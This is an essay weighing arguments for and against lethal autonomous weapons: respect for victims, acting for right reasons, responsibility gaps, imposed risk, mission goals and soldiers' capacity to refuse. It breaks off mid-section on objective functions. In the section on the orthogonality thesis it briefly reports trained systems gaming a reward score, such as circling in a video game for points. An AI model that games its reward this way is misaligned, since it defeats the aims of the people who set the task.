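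Sparrow falls back on the claim that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin. If so, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon shows disrespect for the people it kills, even if the robot is only her tool. In *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, Camosy (2026) similarly objects that leaving human lives at the mercy of robots goes against the principles of "our civilization".

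Public opinion gives this some support. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Red Cross sounds alarm over use of 'killer robots' in future wars* reports an Ipsos survey of 18,795 people in 26 countries, published in 2019 by campaigners against the weapons, in which six in ten opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons. The figure doesn't show whether people objected to disrespect or expected the machines to malfunction. Opposition to the weapons is also much less widespread than horror at mutilating the dead, which is nearly universal. It depends on circumstances too. Polling by Horowitz, which Quillette cites, found that Americans were much more willing to develop these weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so.

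Conventions can also change. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that many people might prefer a higher risk of death at human hands to a lower risk from a machine, much as some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax. They say that a strong and lasting aversion might justify giving up the technology, but they expect this one to fade as robots become familiar, as the reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. They point out that people no longer think artillery less respectful than fighting face to face.

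That prediction may be right, and it seriously weakens an argument from convention. If killing by robots disrespects the victims only because people now feel that it does, it will stop being disrespectful when people stop feeling that way. Sparrow could answer that people also get used to things that are really wrong, as crowds once did to public hangings. But he would then need a reason to think robot killing wrong that doesn't depend on people's feelings, and he has conceded that his best candidate depends on treating the robot as the killer. He admits that the case is "(much) weaker" than critics might like, though he thinks it strong enough to justify a treaty.

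The people at risk may also care more about surviving than about whether a person or a machine decides to shoot. Suppose that over a thousand evenings patrols would shoot five innocent people at the checkpoint and the machine would shoot two. People who queue there every day could sensibly ask for the machine. Sparrow considers a similar claim by Brian Williams, that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army because the army was much more destructive. Sparrow replies that such consent is close to coerced, because the attacker is in effect telling civilians to accept the machine or face something worse, when they may have done nothing to bring the war on themselves.

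He is right that the civilians' preference does not give the attacker permission. But it is still good evidence of whether the machine or the human soldier treats them better, and it would be odd to override it out of respect for them. This reply is weaker when the victims are enemy soldiers, because a machine that spares more civilians may kill just as many enemy soldiers.

Sparrow concedes that autonomous weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. Few civilians are present in submarine warfare, and military targets are fairly easy to recognise in air combat or in attacks on artillery and air defences. He thinks an autonomous weapon confined to such tasks within a defined area might distinguish targets more reliably than humans do. The hardest remaining problem is recognising enemies who are out of the fight, such as a warship's crew when all of them are busy keeping it afloat. He still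 doubts that autonomous weapons can be used ethically against insurgents or in cities for the foreseeable future.

He still supports a ban. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he says it is hard to get very worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and easier to see a problem when people imagine something like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets. That fits his earlier argument, since a mine is plainly a tool and people are more tempted to see an AI model as an agent.

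### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that whoever decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. Just war theory already requires something like this of governments, which must go to war because of their just cause and not use it as a pretext. Purves and his colleagues extend the requirement to each soldier's acts in the fighting. In an example they borrow, a man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up is being generous, but if he gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous, he is being spiteful.

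Their main example, quoted at length in Dombrovszki's *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), is a sociopathic soldier. He takes no pleasure in hurting people but is completely unmoved by it. He joins the army to fight in his country's defence against an invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers and always obeys the rules of distinction and proportionality, but never because he sees anything bad in suffering or death. They argue that if sending him to war troubles us, sending an autonomous weapon should too, because it cannot act for moral reasons either.

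A more ordinary case is a soldier at the checkpoint who wants to shoot the man in the coat and holds fire only because a court martial jailed a friend of his last year. He has done the right thing for a poor reason, and he deserves less praise than a soldier who held fire out of concern for the man. But the man is alive and has no complaint about how he was treated. Armies threaten soldiers with punishment because they don't expect all of them to act from good motives. A sensible commander would not replace this soldier with a kinder one who panicked more often and shot more people.

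So bad reasons, or no reasons, don't by themselves make it wrong to put someone at a checkpoint, but a soldier's reasons do affect what he will do when circumstances change. The soldier who fears prison may shoot when he thinks nobody is watching, and one who understands what killing is may refuse to take part in a massacre. Much of our unease about the sociopath probably comes from suspecting that he would be dangerous in ways the story rules out. A machine doesn't behave worse because no officer is looking, but it may behave worse in situations its testers never tried. This is a good reason not to rely on its record in such situations, though more testing could in principle reduce the worry.

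Purves and his colleagues could reply that a man spared for a bad reason has lost nothing, while a man killed by something that gave his life no weight may have suffered a further wrong. This is a serious reply, but it again raises the question of who is doing the killing. If the machine is a tool, the reasons that count are the commander's, and she may have weighed the man's life carefully.

Dombrovszki similarly argues that right intention is a requirement for political and military leaders, and that it is probably enough if commanders give their orders with the right intention. He also points out that armies want machines without moral feelings, so the resemblance to the sociopath is intended. But the demand for such machines hardly shows that engineers should build them.

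The argument from reasons may also rule out too much. A self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash may have to steer towards one person or another, and it has no moral reasons for its choice. Most people who dislike autonomous weapons still welcome these cars because human error causes most road accidents and the cars may kill fewer people, which is the lower-harm argument applied to traffic.

Purves and his colleagues anticipate the comparison with driverless cars and offer two differences. People build cars for a peaceful purpose, and a car will rarely face a lethal choice, whereas an autonomous weapon will face such choices all the time. Dombrovszki replies to the second point that combatants are legitimate targets, so only mistaken killings of civilians should count, which makes the difference in frequency much smaller. But this reply misses the argument, because if killing requires the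 right reasons, it requires them when the victim is a combatant too.

The difference in purpose is more important, because a weapon often does its job by killing and a car does not. Dombrovszki replies that a state fighting a just war may use weapons to protect innocent people, so a weapon's purpose can also be good. The difference also doesn't explain why it is acceptable for a self-driving car to act without moral reasons. If it is seriously wrong for something that acts without moral reasons to determine who dies, it is also wrong when a car does so, though on a smaller scale. Purves and his colleagues accept this. They say that any artificial intelligence making life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high bar, and that perhaps none can. Their position is consistent, but it would mean keeping human drivers even if they killed many more pedestrians than self-driving cars would.

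### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Sparrow's best-known objection is about responsibility. He put it forward in 2007, and Simpson and Müller set it out before answering it. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Had a pilot done this, he would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow asks whom to charge when the pilot is a machine, and he finds something wrong with each candidate:

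- The designers built a system that learns from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it did.
- The commander gave a lawful order. She is no more responsible for the machine's departure from it than she would be for a human subordinate's disobedience.
- Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer. If it ever could, its life would probably have moral value too, and sending it to war in place of soldiers would save nothing.

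If the laws of war require that someone be responsible for each killing, and machines will regularly kill with nobody responsible (the "responsibility gap"), then it is wrong to use the machines. Dombrovszki adds that programmers work in large teams whose members seldom understand the whole system, and that they may have originally written some of its code for a car.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to relieve others of responsibility but not mature enough to bear it themselves. Simpson and Müller think the example counts against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Nobody hesitates to hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings, because they gave weapons to people who lacked the competence to use them properly. Simpson and Müller accept that there are real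 gaps in responsibility, for example when a child commits a terrible crime that his parents could not have foreseen. But those parents did not arm their child and send him out to fight. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon acts much more like Kony, so the machine's partial independence doesn't excuse her.

This seems right, and it fits the ICRC's reading of the law. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* says that the humans using a weapon must comply with the law, not the weapon itself. If a commander cannot foresee a weapon's behaviour well enough to comply, she should not launch it, and her ignorance is a reason to blame her if she does. MacIntosh (2017) cites the legal scholar Jens Ohlin, who argues that the law can already settle who is responsible. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, likewise maintains that responsibility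 in war remains with humans. By 2016, Sparrow himself suspected that his argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons will have, since some seem to have no agency at all.

A narrower problem remains when people have done everything morality requires and a civilian still dies. Simpson and Müller explain it with the example of a bridge, which an engineer must build to a certain standard of reliability, or "tolerance level", and an official must inspect. If the bridge can carry five tons and collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could do more good elsewhere.

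With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether anyone is at fault. Suppose a malaria drug meets its safety standard if it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. When one man hallucinates, we need to know how many others took the drug before we can say whether it meets that standard. The company may owe him compensation even if it is not to blame.

Simpson and Müller would treat an autonomous weapon in the same way. Public authorities would set how reliably it must attack only combatants, engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders could use it only in the conditions it was licensed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If the standard allowed, say, one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, some civilians would die through nobody's fault. Killing them would still infringe their rights,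 just as turning a runaway trolley onto one worker to save five infringes his, but the people who used the weapon might have acted permissibly.

The scheme depends on good records. A weapon that exactly met a limit of one wrongful attack in 100 would still have about a 40% chance of making at least one in its first 50 attacks, so neither an early wrongful attack nor the absence of one would prove much. Armies would have to investigate a large number of attacks and share their findings with regulators. A grieving family might receive compensation and a set of figures without anyone being found at fault. That would be hard to accept, though families can face the same thing when a soldier makes an honest mistake.

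### When an army may impose the risk

All this assumes that morality allows a weapon to make some mistakes. Simpson and Müller set out the case for allowing none before rejecting it. Civilians in an attacked country have not agreed to run this risk and appear to gain nothing from it. The attacking army protects its own soldiers by sending machines, and so seems to shift danger from people who chose to fight onto civilians. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of the children's novel *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and the other animals always walk. The walkers would bear all the danger without any of the benefit, and it would be natural to blame the driver every time he ran someone over.

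Simpson and Müller want to answer this without assuming that only the total number of deaths matters, so they use a stricter principle from the philosopher James Lenman, under which anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions and be able to justify them to each person affected. Suppose that each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. Lenman compares policies E and F below, and Simpson and Müller add G and H.

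| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe in order to help the rest, which is hard to justify to those million people. A weapon that only minimised expected risk to civilians would still select F over E. Under G some people gain more than others, but everyone is safer than before. H is fairer than G, so it is the better policy if available.

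Let r₁ be the risk of wrongful death that civilians face from an all-human army, and r₂ the risk they face from one that includes autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller argue that these are the right risks to compare, because the civilians are already in a war. If r₂ < r₁, the machines make the civilians safer, just as a new dam makes villagers safer from floods even though it might burst. The attacking soldiers gain more, since they avoid the danger altogether. The arrangement is therefore like G, and no equivalent of H is available, so the civilians have good reason to accept it.

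Simpson and Müller therefore require that r₂ be lower than r₁, and also as low as is technologically feasible. They would not allow an army to put enemy civilians in greater danger to protect its own troops. They would also demand more than Riesen, who would accept a machine that merely matches existing systems. They suggest that machines might meet their requirement when used to stop armoured vehicles crossing a border, or to attack only pickup trucks mounted with heavy guns in areas where fighters are known to operate.

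Sparrow thinks that "better than soldiers" is the wrong standard when innocent lives are at stake. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow argues that we can reasonably demand perfection of soldiers because each of them could, in a clear sense, comply, whereas a commander who sends a machine knows that it will sometimes err. But a commander who sends a thousand frightened soldiers also knows that some of them will shoot the wrong people. If she may send them, it is hard to see why she may not send a machine that will do so less often. Sparrow's point works better against an army that could cheaply improve its machine and doesn't, but the second condition already rules that out.

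Treating the civilians as a single group raises a more serious problem. Suppose soldiers expose each of 1,000 villagers to a 1% risk of wrongful death, so that ten deaths are expected. A machine reduces the risk to 0.2% for 900 of them but raises it to 4% for the other 100, who are farmers, because it often mistakes long farm tools for rifles. The expected deaths fall to 5.8, but the farmers' risk is four times as high as before. This is another case of policy F, and the farmers could reasonably refuse it. Simpson and Müller's own principle requires r₂ to be lower than r₁ for each identifiable group of civilians, which is much harder to achieve and to prove than a lower average.

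The second condition may also require a human. If an operator with a working radio link could catch some of the machine's mistakes, the risk would not be as low as feasible without her. Simpson and Müller's argument would then support a supervised machine. It supports a fully autonomous weapon only where an operator could not help or would do more harm than good. Simpson and Müller also accept that such weapons might make states too ready to go to war, so a weapon could meet both conditions and still be wrong to use, all things considered.

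### Which claims of moral superiority survive

None of these objections refutes the claim that autonomous weapons could produce better outcomes, meaning fewer dead and injured civilians for the same military result. Their proponents grant, at least for the sake of argument, that the weapons might achieve this. A critic could count disrespect as a bad outcome too, but would then have to say how many lives it is worth.

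The argument from reasons does defeat the claim that the machine is a better moral agent than a soldier, because something that cannot see a death as a reason for or against anything is not a moral agent at all. But the lower-harm argument does not depend on the machine being a moral agent. Whether a commander should deploy it is a separate question, and the example of the soldier who spares people only from fear of prison suggests that deploying it is sometimes permissible.

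The argument from respect is an objection to deploying the machine. If the machine itself were the killer, deploying it would wrong the people it killed, and a critic who thinks that wrong can never be justified could reject deployment however few civilians it harmed. But with the weapons that armies are likely to have soon, the officer is more plausibly the killer and the machine her weapon. Sparrow's argument from convention then gives her some reason not to use it, but hardly enough to justify letting three more innocent people die at a checkpoint.

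The responsibility gap also counts against deployment, and it is decisive where nobody can predict how often the weapon will kill the wrong people and nobody can be held responsible for using it. This objection does not rule out the commander using the weapon if regulators can limit how often it makes such errors and check that it stays within the limit, and if it lowers the risk to each group of civilians as far as feasible.

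## The objection that minimising risk does not make the goal a good one

A weapon could meet all of these conditions and still belong to an army that should have stayed at home. People who raise the goals objection can accept that the machine harms fewer civilians than soldiers would. They deny that this makes it good to send the machine. The reasoning they reject runs as follows, where M is a mission such as taking a city:

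1. The machine carries out M with less expected risk to civilians than soldiers would.
2. Less risk to civilians is better, other things being equal.
3. So the machine is better than soldiers at carrying out M, other things being equal.
4. So M should go ahead, or at least it is good to deploy the machine.

The premises support the claim that the machine is better at M, but they don't show that M should go ahead, because they compare two ways of carrying out M and leave out the option of not doing it. Some invented figures for expected civilian deaths illustrate the problem.

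| | Seizing a peaceful city | Stopping a massacre in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Send soldiers | 300 | 300 |
| Send the machine | 50 | 50 |
| Send nobody | 0 | 2,000 |

The machine saves 250 people compared with soldiers in both cases, but the army should stay at home in one and has a strong reason to go in the other. Nobody could tell from the machine's record which case they were in. Deaths are also not all that matters, because an invader who took the city without killing anyone would still have taken it from its residents.

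A person also has to choose the mission, because minimising risk does not determine it. A weapon that only minimised expected risk to civilians would rarely act, since doing nothing usually harms nobody. For it to attack a city, someone must either order it to capture the city and minimise risk only among the ways of doing so, or give the capture enough weight to outweigh the risk to civilians. In both cases, that person has already decided that the city is worth taking.

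### Ability and goals

Instrumental rationality is skill at finding effective means to a given end. A burglar who studies the alarm system and picks a night when the family is away is instrumentally rational, even if burglary is wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal is to make paperclips, turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

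In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung defends the thesis against several critics. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine better than humans at every other kind of reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so should be able to see that pursuing paperclips is not worthwhile. Peter Railton cites evidence that psychopaths' moral failings seem to go with other cognitive deficits. He suggests that a learner may need to become sensitive to moral considerations to understand the world well in general. If so, very capable machines might usually turn out moral, even if immoral ones are possible.

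Dung replies that understanding morality is different from caring about it. The paperclip machine might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to act on them, because changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. Olle Häggström has described a way round this reply. The machine would be motivated to act morally if there are objective moral truths, a very intelligent machine would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. Dung notes that these assumptions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards the link between judgement and motivation. But he points out that believers in the link use it to decide what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine declared killing wrong and then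 killed everyone, they would conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so their view does not rule out such a machine.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an intelligent machine must be moral. It is weaker against Railton, whose claim is about what usually happens when something learns. Against him, Dung relies on the fact that engineers train many current systems by rewarding them for a score the engineers choose. Such systems can become very good at raising a pointless score, and some have learned to go round in circles in a video game because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether engineers could also train a machine with a very wide range of abilities on any score they liked.

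The goals objection doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. Brilliant generals have served terrible governments, so skill in war can serve a bad cause, and so can skill at sparing civilians. Software that recognises civilians so that a weapon can avoid them would also help an army that wanted to find and kill them. The orthogonality thesis matters more to someone who hopes that an intelligent enough weapon would recognise an unjust war and stay out of it. Even if Railton is right and such weapons are possible, an army that found this trait in testing would probably treat it as a fault and buy a different weapon.

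### A careful machine and a conscript who might desert

Suppose a country invades its neighbour without just cause to seize a port city. Its generals can send conscripts, who are frightened and badly trained, and who would kill 300 civilians and 400 of the city's defenders. Or they can send autonomous weapons, which would also kill 400 defenders but only 50 civilians. The weapons will not desert, but some of the conscripts don't want to be there, and if enough of them desert, the attack will fail.

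Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, would judge the conscripts by how they fight. He thinks soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, even if their own side is in the wrong, because they are not responsible for the war. He describes war as a relation between "political entities and their human instruments", and notes that soldiers often wrote in letters and memoirs that the enemy's soldiers were as blameless as they were. The right does not cover killing prisoners or the wounded, and Walzer does not extend it to the rulers who start wars. So the conscripts do nothing wrong merely by attacking the city's defenders, but their government is guilty of aggression whatever it sends to fight.

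By this standard the machines fight better than the conscripts, because they kill far fewer civilians, but this does not strengthen the government's case for war. In a passage quoted in The Past's *War Classics*, Walzer writes that war is always judged twice, once for the reasons for fighting and once for the means.

Walzer's equal right to kill extends less clearly to an army of machines. He grants it to soldiers partly because they are victims too, trapped in what he calls "a shared servitude", and this reason does not apply to machines. He also holds that soldiers lose their protection from attack because they are dangerous to others. If the invader sends only machines, the defenders who shoot at them may endanger nobody. In practice, technicians, drivers and officers will be behind the machines, and the defenders will threaten them if they can. But the fewer people the invader exposes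 to danger, the harder it is to explain on Walzer's terms why the invader may kill the defenders.

In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, Jeff McMahan (2004) denies that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill, even when they are conscripts. If a villain attacks you for no good reason and you fight back, the danger you now pose to him does not give him a right to kill you. Walzer agrees when the villain is an ordinary criminal. In his example, a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun is guilty of murder and cannot plead self-defence. But he treats soldiers differently because governments coerce and deceive them into fighting, until personal choice "effectively disappears".

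McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates this pressure, since some soldiers could have resisted or found out that their war was unjust, and others were happy to go. But his main answer is that pressure and ignorance are at best excuses. An excuse shows that someone is not to blame for what he did, whereas a justification shows that he was right to do it. The conscript whose government would have jailed him for refusing may have an excuse for killing the city's defenders, but he has still killed people who had every right to be there.

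McMahan also uses the opening of a war to show that Walzer's position is unstable. Suppose the invader begins by bombing the barracks of an army that has not mobilised and has no plans to fight anyone. The soldiers asleep inside threaten nobody, so by Walzer's test they have not lost their protection from attack. Many civilians would also fight if attacked, so the soldiers' willingness to do so does not remove that protection. It would be odd if the invaders could not permissibly kill these soldiers in their beds but could kill them that afternoon, once they had picked up rifles to defend their country. An autonomous weapon that hit only the barracks might harm no civilians, but on McMahan's view everyone it killed would have died wrongfully.

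In the port city, the lower-harm argument compares civilian deaths, which the machines cut from 300 to 50, or by five sixths. But if McMahan is right, the 400 defenders have done nothing to lose their right to live, so their deaths count too, and the total falls from 700 to 450, or by a little over a third. If the machines were also better at fighting and killed 700 defenders, they would cause 750 wrongful deaths, 50 more than the conscripts, while still killing 250 fewer civilians.

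*Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* (McMahan, 2007) argues that soldiers who cannot tell whether their war is just have more reason to refuse than to obey, because of the moral risk. But McMahan doesn't want to punish everyone who fights on the wrong side, and thinks most of them have excuses that reduce their blame, sometimes to nothing. Sending machines would remove many of the people with the best excuses, leaving the officers who launched the machines and the officials who ordered the attack. These people generally know more about the war than a conscript does and have more freedom to refuse.

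The machines do have one moral advantage here unrelated to civilians, which is that they spare the soldiers they replace. Strawser wanted to spare the soldiers of an army that is acting justly, but on Walzer's view or McMahan's, many conscripts in an army that is acting unjustly deserve to be spared too.

International law is consistent with Walzer's view. In an article reprinted for an Open University course, McMahan accepts that the law does not make it a crime merely to take part in an unjust war. There is a good practical reason for this, since soldiers who would be criminals however they fought would have less reason to follow the rules of war. But McMahan seems right that this does not give the invaders a moral right to kill the city's defenders. Walzer and McMahan disagree about whether a careful invader wrongs the soldiers it kills, but this matters little to the goals objection,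 because neither would infer from a low civilian toll that the invader may take the city.

### What supporters of the machine can answer

Supporters can reply that they claim only that if the war is going to happen anyway, it is better to fight it with the machine. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, gave a version of this reply on American television in 2025, when he said the choice is "between smart weapons and dumb weapons" rather than between smart weapons and none (Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots*).

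This is a sound reply for people who cannot stop the war. A family in the port city has no say in whether the invasion happens and can reasonably hope that the invader sends machines. But the president who orders the invasion can't treat his own decision as fixed and then take credit for carrying it out in the gentlest way. A bank robber who is going to rob the bank anyway should carry the gun that is least likely to hit a bystander, but he could also choose not to rob it. The reply also fails if the president invades only because he has the machines, since without them there would have been no war.

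Luckey compares weapons for the same fight and leaves out the people who would otherwise be carrying them. A manufacturer that relies on this comparison also assumes that its customer would attack anyway. If the government buying its machines could not take the city without them, that assumption is false and the sale has helped to bring about the attack.

Another reply is that most infantry soldiers also receive their goals from someone else, just as Riesen says machines inherit theirs from us. The conscript did not choose the port city as a target, and he will probably do as he is told. If inheriting goals makes it wrong to use a machine, it should also make it wrong to use an army.

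Minimising risk does not make a goal good, but so far this objection is not specific to autonomous weapons. Someone could make the same faulty inference, from lower risk to a good goal, about a more accurate rifle or a better-trained platoon. To count bad goals against the machine but not the soldier, an opponent has to show that the two respond to such goals differently.

Supporters can add that 50 civilian deaths are less bad than 300, even when the killers had no right to be there. It would be strange to say that the other 250 lives matter less because a bad government spared them. But this reply only works if the machine is the lesser evil overall, which depends on what the invader does with the city afterwards and on whether the conscripts would really have taken it.

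### Whether the soldiers might refuse

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Alex Leveringhaus (2022) points out that a soldier, unlike a machine, can refuse to carry out an order. Soldiers have often held their fire when told to attack, whereas a machine that has selected its target goes on to kill it. Once the machine is on its way without a human operator, nobody can change their mind about the killing. Leveringhaus thinks this is a moral loss even when the target is an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed.

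Leveringhaus argues that being able to spare an enemy matters even when the enemy has no right to be spared, because rights are not the whole of morality. Many soldiers are killed because of where they happened to be, without having done anything in particular. Someone who lets one of them go out of pity does a good thing that nobody could have demanded. This argument is easier to accept than the claim that every killing by a machine violates the victim's dignity, which Leveringhaus doubts.

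Another difficulty is that modern weapons have already made such second thoughts rare. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on people they never saw. Leveringhaus replies that the pilot still has to decide to press the button. He accepts that an operator who supervises an automatic weapon may have almost no chance to override it, and concludes that many existing weapons are more troubling than people assume.

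There is a limit to how many lives the ability to show mercy can be worth. Leveringhaus concedes that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced casualties, the saving could justify losing that ability. He only insists that the saving be large and that supporters of the weapons prove it. That seems fair when one enemy soldier's life is at stake. But if the machine kills 250 fewer civilians, the mercy that a few conscripts might have shown is a weak reason to send them instead.

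Refusing a whole mission can save many more people. In early 2011, huge crowds gathered in Cairo's Tahrir Square to demand that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, step down. The army said it would not fire on them, and Mubarak fell. Opponents of autonomous weapons point out that machines would have had no such scruples, and that with enough of them Mubarak might have stayed in power. The Geneva talks are about weapons in war, so a resulting treaty might not stop a ruler from using such machines against his own people.

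How often soldiers would have to refuse for this to outweigh the machine's better aim depends on how bad the mission is. Let s be the number of civilians the soldiers would kill if they attacked, and m the number the machine would kill. Let H be the number who would die later because the attack succeeded, for example under an occupation. If q is the probability that the soldiers refuse and the attack never happens, then

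expected deaths with soldiers = (1 − q)(s + H)

expected deaths with the machine = m + H

Sending soldiers leads to fewer deaths when q is greater than (s − m)/(s + H). For the port city, s is 300 and m is 50. If nobody dies after the city falls, the conscripts would have to refuse more than 83% of the time. That threshold drops to about 19% if the occupation would kill 1,000 people, and to less than 3% if it would kill 10,000.

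This simple model favours the soldiers, because it assumes that a refusal stops the attack for good and causes no deaths. Real rulers can shoot deserters and send another regiment. Whole armies seldom refuse to fight a foreign enemy, so in an ordinary invasion the machine may well do better. The case for keeping soldiers is much stronger when a ruler wants a massacre, because many more lives depend on a refusal and soldiers are probably more reluctant to shoot a crowd that may include their relatives. But if the mission is to stop a massacre, a refusal leads to more deaths.

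### The same freedom lets soldiers commit atrocities

A soldier who can disobey a bad order can also disobey a good one. Leveringhaus mentions Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, an American soldier in Afghanistan who left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage that nobody had ordered. Prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. A machine that attacked only the kinds of target its commanders had specified would not have carried out such an attack.

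The Egyptian army held its fire in Tahrir Square in 2011, but this doesn't show that human soldiers were essential to the outcome. The restraint was largely a decision by commanders, and generals who would not order their troops to fire might also have declined to launch machines. Human control of the weapons also did not protect protesters in August 2013, when Egyptian security forces killed hundreds of people while clearing a protest camp elsewhere in Cairo.

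Leveringhaus discusses the reply that humans are also unpredictable, though he is thinking mainly of accidents. He answers that autonomous weapons cannot yet do most of what soldiers do, so soldiers will still be present and able to commit crimes. He doubts that today's machines would do any better, and adds that a heavily armed machine can do more damage than any single soldier. These points justify caution about the machines armies have now, but they don't show that the freedom to disobey prevents more deaths than it causes.

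The value of a soldier's freedom to disobey depends mostly on the orders. Under a government that wants its forces to spare civilians, disobedience will often mean murders like those Bales committed, and a machine that reliably follows the rules is an improvement. Under a government that wants civilians dead, disobedience may be their only protection. An army that relies on human judgement will have both conscripts who desert and soldiers who murder families, so any comparison with machines should count both.

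### Who decides what the machine will refuse

An engineer might try to get the benefits of refusal without the atrocities. Arkin's ethical governor already blocks some attacks that the control software proposes, and the engineer could add a rule against firing on unarmed crowds. A machine with this rule would have held its fire in Tahrir Square, and it would not have gone out at night to take revenge.

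Mubarak could not quickly change his soldiers' consciences, but a ruler with an army of machines can order technicians to delete the rule against firing on a crowd. The technicians might refuse, but he would need to persuade or frighten only a few of them, whereas with soldiers he would need the obedience of thousands. This is perhaps the most serious form of the worry about refusal, because it doesn't require soldiers to be especially kind, only that a large number of people be harder to control than a small one.

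So somebody has to decide which values the machine will have and who may change them. If it is built to do exactly what its commander intends, it will carry out the commander's bad intentions as well as the good ones. Much research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue) tries to achieve something like this, and it would prevent some disasters, such as those caused by a machine taking an order too literally.

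Engineers could instead let the machine learn from examples of good conduct, but someone would have to choose the examples. Examples from ordinary soldiers would include the conduct of the frightened patrol, and taking them from experts in military ethics would require someone to choose the experts. More data would not remove this choice, because what people do in war does not show what they ought to do.

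Some philosophers who work on alignment conclude that, because people disagree deeply about morality, nobody should simply install the values they believe to be true. They want principles that people with very different beliefs could accept as fair after thinking them over. One way to look for such principles is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. In the case of the port city, people would choose the machine's rules without knowing whether they lived there or in the country about to invade it.

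People in that position would surely want the machine to spare civilians. They would also want it to be useless to an aggressor, but that is much harder to write into a rule. The invading government will say that its war is defensive, and it will supply the information on which the machine acts. A rule that the machine should serve only just causes would then permit both sides' machines to attack. Rules that both sides can accept therefore tend to leave out the justice of the cause. McMahan quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that the rules for combatants "must abstract from all consideration of the justice of the war". A fair way of choosing the machine's values would therefore probably produce something close to the existing laws of war, and a machine that followed those laws could still take the city.

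Fairness matters more in deciding who can change the rules. At present the army that buys the weapon chooses the weapon's values, and the people it may kill have no say. If an outside body had to approve every change, it could be harder for a ruler to delete the rule about crowds overnight. The body would need access to military software, which states guard closely. A ruler planning a massacre could also throw the inspectors out, though that would at least give other governments some warning.

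### How much of the lower-harm argument survives

The goals objection barely weakens the lower-harm argument when an army has a just cause. If the mission is to stop a massacre, and the machine would cause 50 civilian deaths where soldiers would cause 300, the army has a strong reason to send the machine. It would lose some chances to show mercy, which have some value, but Leveringhaus himself would accept that loss if the machine spared enough lives.

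An aggressor can use only the conditional version of the argument. If it will take the city whatever anyone else does, the civilians there are better off facing machines than human soldiers, provided the soldiers were unlikely to save them by deserting. The aggressor's leaders still ought to call off the attack, and they cannot cite the 250 people they spared as a reason for attacking.

Governments deciding whether to allow autonomous weapons in general have a harder problem, because armies that try to spare civilians and armies that mean to kill them will both buy the weapons. Suppose that machines replace soldiers in ten operations. In nine of them, the machines save 250 civilians each, or 2,250 in all. In the tenth, a ruler uses them to massacre 3,000 people, which soldiers would have refused to do. Overall, 750 more people die than if soldiers had been sent. If soldiers would have carried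 out the massacre too, the machines save 2,250 lives.

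## The choices that must be made before civilian risk can be minimised

Even an army with a just cause can't program its weapons only to minimise the risk to civilians, because a weapon that counted only the harm its own fire might cause would never shoot. The weapon at the checkpoint sometimes shot, but only because its calculation included the people a bomber might kill. Most military targets, such as a radar or an ammunition store, don't threaten civilians so directly. The objective function therefore has to give some value to military success, and someone has to decide how much.

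### Two formulas and a command post

Let p be the probability that an attack succeeds and E the expected number of civilians it harms. An engineer can set a required chance of success and have the weapon look for the least harmful way of reaching it:

minimise E, subject to p ≥ p_min

Or the engineer can give the target a value V and civilian harm a weight w, and combine them in one score:

maximise V·p − w·E

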